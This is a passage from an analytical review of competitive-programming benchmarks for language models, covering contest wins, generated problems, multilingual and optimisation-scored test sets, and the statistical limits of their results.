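The two successes are impressive, but the evidence is thin. Xinzhiyuan graded the programs on its own computer and never submitted them to Codeforces, whose tests rejected ten of the eleven people who tried the problem. The brute-force check covers only games with up to four pieces a side. The two programs agreed on six large inputs, but both rely on the same rule and could share a mistake. The contestants had two hours to solve seven problems, while the models were given one at a time. The test can't rank the three models because it used only two problems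 and gave the models different tools. Gemini could write files and run programs, while GPT could only run commands in a read-only environment.

### What a contest win measures

Live contests almost completely remove the risk of contamination, and their problems are as hard as any that people set for each other. A win is therefore good evidence that a system can solve new problems that defeat nearly all human contestants.

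The main weakness is the small number of problems. A system with a true success rate of 55% on problems like AtCoder's would solve all five about one time in twenty, and a system with a true rate of 78% would solve twelve out of twelve about as often. Perfect scores in these contests are therefore compatible with quite frequent failures on similar problems.

Each contest also tests very few systems. The 2025 ICPC finals are the only one of these events where two leading companies' systems worked on the same problems, and their results differed by two problems. A win at AtCoder by OpenAI and one at the IOI by a Nemotron system don't show which system is better. The results also depend on the selection software, hardware and number of attempts used with each model. Asking the same model for one program should give a much lower score, as Nano-CC's 291 and 468 points on IOI 2025 illustrate.

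### When models pass the best human

Difficulty ratings are calculated from human successes and failures, so they are imprecise for problems that no contestant solves. None of the twelve AtCoder finalists solved C or E. Under the rating formula, twelve people would all fail a problem rated at their own level only once in 4,096 contests. They would all fail about 5% of the time if it were rated 220 points above them, and half the time if it were rated 490 points above. The finalists' failure therefore suggests that each problem is at least 220 points above their level, but it sets no upper limit, and the rating of a system that solves either problem is just as uncertain.

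The same problem affects models' ratings. For a solver rated 3,800, about the level of the best human, even a hundred problems rated 3,000 would leave a standard error of 175 points, because that solver would be expected to fail only about one of them. Few human results exist above that level to calibrate the scale.

Percentiles such as LiveOIBench's reach their 100% maximum even earlier, once a system beats every contestant. At the 2026 IOI, systems that scored 510 and 590 would both have done so. Their points would still differ, so a test based on human contests should report points alongside rank. The Nemotron system was still 64.6 points short of the maximum of 600.

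The problems that are hardest for humans may also not be the hardest for models. At AtCoder, the runner-up's 4,300 points can only have come from A, B and D. OpenAI's system quickly solved C, which no finalist solved, but needed three hours for D. The finalists may have skipped C because D was worth more, so this case is only suggestive. In another suggestive case, at the ICPC finals, Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, which no human team solved, but failed two problems that human teams solved.

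When several systems solve every problem, the time they take can still separate them. Minaiev said that earlier contests took under an hour while this one took several, which indicates that D and E were harder for the system, a difference its perfect score doesn't reflect. But a system can also finish sooner by using more processors, so comparing times is fair only if the systems have the same computing resources.

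## 2025 to 2026: larger sets and tasks beyond contests

Contests produce new problems slowly, and AI systems now win some of the hardest contests. In response, some test designers use language models to write more problems, or reuse existing problems in new forms. Others set harder tasks, including some for which nobody knows the best possible answer.

### Language models as problem setters

Contest setters often start from an old problem. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, interviewed eight expert setters, and all eight said that they often add, remove or change conditions in an existing one. AutoCode, the system the researchers built, has a language model do the same:

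1. The system picks a random Codeforces problem rated below 2,200.
2. The model changes its conditions and writes a new statement and two programs. The fast program serves as the official solution. The other is a slow brute-force program, simple enough that it is very unlikely to be wrong.
3. The model writes software that generates test inputs, including the small cases, and software that throws out any input breaking the stated limits.
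4. Both programs run on the tests. The system keeps the problem only if their answers agree wherever the slow program finishes in time.

This check raised the share of correct official solutions from 86% to 94%, but it also removed 27% of the problems and appears to have been wasteful. Of every 100 problems, 14 began with a wrong solution, and about 4 of the 73 that survived still had one. The check therefore removed about 10 problems with wrong solutions and 17 with correct ones.

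Waste matters little when generating another problem takes only some computing time. The remaining 6% is a bigger worry when the problems are used as a test. A wrong official solution produces wrong expected outputs, so correct programs fail and a perfect model would score about 94%, even with ten times as many problems.

The difficulty of a new problem is harder to check than its correctness. Codeforces rates problems from the results of contestants, and nobody has competed on a generated problem. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the new problems were 334 rating points harder than the originals on average, 498 points for those that experts judged novel and 108 for the rest. Since the originals were below 2,200, most of the new problems should fall well short of 3,000, where LiveCodeBench Pro's Hard tier begins. (The averages don't fit another of their figures, that 23% of the problems have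 novel designs. With that share, the overall average would be about 198, so the figures must cover different groups of problems.)

A generated set may also contain few problems of the right difficulty. The model solved only about 5% of the problems at a rate between 10% and 50% of its attempts, and 4.2% were sound problems that it could write but not solve. A set of 1,000 might therefore include only 50 to 100 problems that are very useful for testing models at the generator's level.

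Zhou and colleagues had top competitors grade the problems. The competitors considered 61.6% good enough for training models and 3.2% good enough for a championship. OpenAI's o3 could not have replaced them as a grader. Its judgements correlated with theirs at only 0.07 on quality and 0.11 on novelty, while the competitors' judgements correlated with each other at 0.71.

The experts' main complaint was that the models mostly recombine known techniques. One of the better problems starts from a grid of zeros and ones. A "portal" is a rectangle of a given size with ones along its edges and zeros inside, ignoring the corners. The solver picks one rectangle of that size and must find the fewest flips of whole rows or columns within it that make a portal. Flipping a row or column twice changes nothing, so once the solver decides whether to flip one inner row, the target pattern fixes every other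 choice, leaving two options per rectangle. A table of running totals, a standard tool, makes the checks fast.

That is a decent problem, but experienced contestants know both of its ideas. If generated problems tend to test knowledge, where Zheng and colleagues found models strongest, a test made from them will probably overstate models' ability.

Companies also use generated problems for training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training collection made up of problems based on ideas from computer science papers, problems based on a list of 1,000 algorithms, and problems that merge two earlier ones. Its developers ran code to remove faulty solutions and tests. Such training exposes a model to the same kind of recombined problem that a generated test would contain, even if no test problem has leaked.

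### Better tests and new uses for old problems

The same software can write new hidden tests for existing problems. Zhou and colleagues compared their tests with four earlier suites on 7,538 problems. They used about 196,000 human-written programs with known verdicts, half of them correct. The last column shows what a model would score if all its programs were correct.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Score of a perfect model |
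|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 85.9% |

Zhou and colleagues blame invalid test inputs for many of the rejections, because a correct program can crash on an input that the problem statement rules out. But the CodeContests figure is hard to reconcile with *CodeHacker*, which found that the same archive's tests rejected at most about 15% of correct programs. The two studies used different selections of problems, and perhaps ran the programs differently. Until somebody explains the gap, it's safer to trust the ranking of the test suites than the exact percentages.

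On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the new tests wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct programs and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. GPT-5 wrote these tests instead of o3, and the programs came from language models instead of people, so it isn't clear which change lowered the error rates. The 1.2% false-rejection rate is still larger than the gap between the top two models on LiveCodeBench.

Another approach is to require more than a working program for each problem. *VeriContest* (2026) takes 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces and adds a formal specification, a Rust program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. For *Two Sum*, the specification would require two different positions whose numbers add up to the target. If it didn't require the positions to differ, it would accept positions 0 and 0 for the list 3, 2, 4 and the target 6, using the 3 twice. To catch such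 omissions, the benchmark also includes inputs paired with wrong outputs, which a complete specification must reject. Requiring proofs should raise the difficulty ceiling, since a program that passes every test may still be hard to prove correct. But the problems are old and public, so a model may already know the algorithms.

### Twelve languages, the same problems

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends every LiveCodeBench problem to twelve programming languages, from Python and C++ to Kotlin and Scala. Most of the work was on the LeetCode problems, which ask for a Python function. Software rewrites their tests as plain text that a program in any language can read. For example, the list 3, 2, 2 and the number 2 become two lines of input. The full set has 1,055 problems, or 12,660 problem-language pairs.

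The main results cover 24 models on problems from February to May 2025. That window has 131 problems, which makes 1,572 pairs. How much the extra pairs help depends on ρ, the correlation between a model's results on the same problem in two languages. With n problems in m languages, the set is worth

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems.

| Correlation ρ | Independent problems | Standard error at a score of 70% |
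|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,572 | 1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 491 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 242 | 2.9 points |
| 0.8 | 160 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 131 | 4.0 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred languages would give only about as much information as 260 problems. The actual correlation is probably high when a model can't find the method, because it will then fail in every language, but it may be low near the ceiling. In the LeetCode test by Rua and colleagues, failures in some languages but not others were far more common than failures in all seven. Extra languages also don't fix faulty problems, since a wrong expected output is repeated in all twelve languages.

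Ivanova and colleagues ran every model ten times and report the spread between runs, which doesn't include the error from the choice of problems. In Python, Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode scored 74.0% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1%, a difference of about four problems out of 131. They call Qwen3 consistently stronger in Python, but the gap is too small to support that claim. In Rust, GPT-OSS led with 70.5% to Qwen3's 47.7%, a gap of about four standard errors even if each model had attempted each problem only once.

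The set provides new information, but mostly about languages rather than which model is better at solving problems. Python had the highest average score and Scala the lowest. The gap between languages was most extreme for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which solved 64.4% of the problems in Python and 2.8% in Rust. A model that has found the right method for a problem shouldn't need to find it again in another language, so most of this drop must come from writing Rust or following the output format.

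The conversion may have made the problems slightly harder. Ivanova and colleagues compared their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores in 17 cases, and theirs were lower in 16, by about three points on average over all 17. They attribute this to normal variation between leaderboards, but that should raise some scores as well as lower others. The choice of dates also protects against contamination less well than they intended. They list August 2025 as the approximate cutoff for the GPT-OSS models, which is later than every problem in the window. That is the models' release date, and their training data probably ends earlier, but the paper's table doesn't rule out contamination for the leading model.

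### FormulaOne

AAI's *FormulaOne*, released in July 2025, generates its problems automatically and has a much higher difficulty ceiling. Each problem concerns a graph, which is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). The program must add up the weights of all sets of vertices that have a certain property.

One easy property is being a dominating set, which means that every vertex outside the set has a neighbour inside it. In a row of three vertices, a–b–c, five sets qualify: b alone, a and b, b and c, a and c, and all three. If every set has weight 1, the answer is 5.

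Checking every set is impractical for a large graph because each extra vertex doubles the number of sets. If the graph resembles a tree, a program can instead process a few vertices at a time, remembering only how the partial sets interact with those vertices. For dominating sets, it is enough to mark each of these vertices as inside the set, outside and already dominated, or outside and not yet dominated.

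On a–b–c, the window first covers a and b, then drops a. Dropping a vertex that is not yet dominated makes the partial set invalid, because the program will never process its other neighbours. This rules out the set with neither a nor b. Three partial sets remain, two with b inside and one with b outside but dominated by a. The window then adds c. With b inside, c can be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 sets. With b outside, c must be in, which gives one more set and a total of 5.

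The properties come from monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about vertices and sets of vertices. Bruno Courcelle proved that, for any property in this language, some program of this kind runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, as long as the graph is sufficiently tree-like. AAI can therefore generate a nearly unlimited number of problems and know that each has a fast solution, though working out what the program must remember can be very hard.

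Suppose the sets must be connected and contain at least four vertices. A program must stop counting the vertices in each partial set at four, because recording exact sizes keeps thousands of cases apart unnecessarily and makes it far too slow on large graphs. It must also record whether a connected piece has already left the window, since nothing can join that piece later. When two branches of the tree meet, it must avoid counting the vertices in the window twice. The leading models of 2025 made mistakes on all of these points.

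Some problems also reward mathematical insight. One asks for sets that contain no path of four vertices (without other edges between them) and no cycle of odd length. A graph that meets the first condition has an odd cycle only if it has a triangle, and every triangle appears in full in some window. A program can therefore check each window for triangles instead of tracking odd cycles separately, which takes a lot of bookkeeping.

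The problems come in three tiers:

| Tier | Problems | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 100 | moderate |
| Deeper | 100 | challenging |
| Deepest | 20 | research |

AAI gave the models a lot of help. Software supplied the window-by-window route through the graph, so the models only had to write five short functions. The prompt included three solved examples, and the time limits allowed up to 100 times the expected running time. To test the programs, AAI compared their answers with brute-force results on small graphs, checked that different routes through the same graph gave the same answer, and ran the programs on large graphs to catch slow methods.

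AAI gave o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts per problem, and o3-Pro and Grok 4 Heavy one attempt. Of the 120 problems in the two harder tiers, Grok 4 Heavy solved none and the other three models solved one each. All four did substantially better on the Shallow tier.

The harder tiers were too hard for these models, and one success in 120 has a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.6%, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Yet an early version of o3 had done very well on Codeforces, and working through a tree in this way is a standard contest technique. AAI concluded that contest ratings don't measure the deep reasoning that research needs. A near-zero score alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, as it was with LiveCodeBench Pro's Hard tier.

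These scores date from July 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. Models have probably risen above the floor on FormulaOne since then, as they probably did on the Hard tier within a year of its release. Scores on FormulaOne may rise in jumps because AAI builds its problems from a shared stock of components. A model that learns to track connected pieces correctly could start solving many problems at once, so the 120 problems may provide less evidence than 120 independent ones. The Deepest tier is so small that it would reveal only a large gap between two models.

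### Tasks graded by how good the answer is

For many practical tasks, such as planning delivery routes or packing boxes, computers cannot find the best answer in reasonable time. A test can still grade the answers by comparing route lengths or leftover space. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests, the type that OpenAI's system won at the 2026 World Tour Finals. Some of the original contests lasted four hours, and others more than two weeks.

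This kind of score has no ceiling in principle, but it's difficult to average because one task might be scored in metres and another in profit. A common solution is to divide each result by the best one so far, but then a new model's result can reverse the order of two older models. Suppose model X gets 100 points on the first task and 60 on the second, while model Y gets 80 on both. The best results are 100 and 80, so Y leads with 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 to X's 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. If a third model then gets 160 on the second task, X leads with 1 + 0.375 = 1.375 to Y's 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

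*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead scores programs against fixed reference points, giving 0 to a program that does no better than a trivial method and 100 to one that matches a human expert. Of its 156 open-ended problems, 107 come mostly from programming contests, rewritten so that there is no known best answer, and 49 come from computer science research, for example on databases and security.

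One problem, adapted from the 2025 IOI, asks for a square map on which certain countries must touch and others must not. The smaller the map, the better. If K is the map's width and N the number of countries, the score is

100 × (6 − K/N) / (6 − 1.5),

limited to the range from 0 to 100, where 1.5 is the expert's ratio. For an example with five countries, GPT-5 produced a map 15 cells wide, which scores 67. The expert's map was 7 cells wide, a ratio of 1.4, which scores 100. A map 6 cells wide would also score 100, so the ceiling is back, at the level of the human expert.

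Mang and colleagues plan to raise the reference when models reach it. They say this preserves comparability between versions, but it would change old scores. In another problem, the program must find a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers with as few questions as possible. The trivial method needs about 10,000 questions and the expert's about 6,000, so a program that needs 7,000 scores 75. With a new reference of 5,000 questions, the same program would score 60. Researchers could rescore old programs if they had kept them, but published averages would be out of date.

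The researchers tested nine models without tools. The table shows average scores for seven of them:

| Model | Contest-based, one attempt | Contest-based, best of five | Research, one attempt | Research, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4 | 52.1 | 27.0 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.7 | 24.2 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5 | 24.6 | 21.0 | 39.1 |
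| GPT-5.1 | 11.8 | 21.6 | 28.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 44.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 38.3 |

Human experts averaged 95.4 on the contest-based problems, so the models had plenty of room to improve. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because reviewers accepted a problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's. Reviewers didn't apply this filter to newer models, so progress may look a little faster than it was.

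Gemini 3 Pro's lead on the contest-based problems is convincing. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 29 can't have a standard error above 4.4 points on 107 problems, so its 14-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is at least 2.6 standard errors. The next five models on these problems are within four points of each other, which could easily be chance. If a model's scores on individual problems have a standard deviation of about 30 points, detecting a four-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 880 problems without pairing. On the 49 research problems, the standard error could be as large as 6.5 points, and the top four models are within five points of each other. Mang and colleagues also count variants of the same task, such as a version with a stricter memory limit, as separate problems, so the number of independent problems is smaller than 49, as with Multi-LCB's total.

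Models with similar averages can also perform very differently. Grok 4 averaged 13.7 on the contest-based problems, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 15.0. But Grok beat the trivial method on only 16 of the 107 problems and averaged about 91 on those, while Claude beat it on 58 and averaged about 28. Grok would therefore suit someone who needs an excellent answer now and then, and Claude someone who needs a usable answer most of the time.

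Small changes in the prompt can affect these scores more than switching to a new model. In a problem about packing irregular blocks into a rectangle, GPT-5 often tracked the blocks as a list of moves, which made overlaps hard to detect. About 30% of its programs were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. When the researchers added one sentence telling it to use a grid, nearly 80% of its programs scored between 80 and 85. The task can be solved in many ways, and the score depends heavily on which one the model uses.

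Mang and colleagues also report that more reasoning stopped helping. GPT-5 scored 15.3 at its medium reasoning setting and 12.6 at high. The 2.7-point drop is small relative to the noise in a set of this size, so it shows at most that the high setting wasn't much better.

A commercial program can replace the human expert as the reference. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether models can design algorithms for large planning problems in operations research, such as routing and scheduling, and compares the results with those of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest based on it, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the strongest model. On 39% of the large cases, its program got within 1% of Gurobi's answer, or beat it, in the same time or less. The programs were allowed to call Gurobi. *FrontierOR* lists misstated constraints and output in the wrong format as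 the most common failures, ahead of coding errors. *FrontierOR* has 180 problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points if each problem counts once. Scoring each case as a success or failure makes the results easy to average, but gives no extra credit for beating Gurobi by a wide margin.

Researchers also use these problems to compare ways of searching for solutions, often with very small samples. *LabBook* (2026), a study of how models can learn from their earlier experiments, uses 58 problems, 49 of them from FrontierCS. The other nine include individual well-known puzzles, such as fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Success on one such puzzle can be a real discovery, but it is very weak evidence of how the method would do on another.

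### Do contest scores carry over to other work?

Jain and colleagues found correlations above 0.88 between LiveCodeBench's four tasks, which is some evidence that contest skill is general. But all four tasks use contest-style problems, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Nearly any two sensible tests will correlate strongly across such a wide range. If the models were only a quarter as spread out in ability, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.4. A contest score that separates weak models from strong ones can therefore still be a poor guide to choosing between two leading models.

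There is even less evidence on human preference. Ivanova and colleagues write that older sets such as HumanEval and APPS correlate weakly with human judgement and that LiveCodeBench addresses their shortcomings. They credit its fresh problems and filtering by release date, which reduce contamination but give no reason to expect that people will prefer the programs of a model that scores well. They report no measurement of that preference.

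OpenAI's o3 did better than o1 both in programming contests and at repairing real software. The two models differed in many ways, so both gains may have a common cause, such as better training overall, without one skill producing the other.

FrontierCS tested eight models on both contest-based and research problems, not counting Grok, because Mang and colleagues used different versions of it. As a rough check of whether the two kinds of problem give similar results, the correlation between the models' average scores over five attempts is 0.43. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Establishing a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models.

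The Claude models account for much of the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last or next to last on the contest-based problems and in the middle on the research ones. Mang and colleagues read its programs and found that they usually ran without errors but lacked the clever methods that score well. On research tasks, a working program that uses existing tools correctly can earn about 50 points. They connect this pattern with Claude's top results on SWE-bench Verified and suggest that models tuned for software work may still struggle with open-ended algorithmic problems. Their explanation is plausible but rests on one company's models.

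People who see contest skill as a useful general signal can point out that contest problems, like most programming, require reading a specification closely, choosing a method, handling awkward cases and writing code that runs. Models that improved greatly at contests between 2024 and 2026 also improved greatly at nearly everything else. A model that fails easy contest problems would probably not be a good programmer.

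Contest problems may test a narrow skill because they leave out connecting to other software, debugging old code and working with other people, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. Ficek and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They got a 54-point gain by training on contest problems alone, and nobody would expect the same training to improve a model's ordinary software work that much. Another model's skill did not transfer between programming languages, as it scored 64% in Python but 3% on the same problems in Rust.

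The two positions are compatible. If companies train models broadly, contest scores rise along with other abilities and are a fair proxy for them. Once a company trains heavily on contest problems, the scores become a weaker proxy, and outsiders usually can't tell from a score which kind of training produced it.
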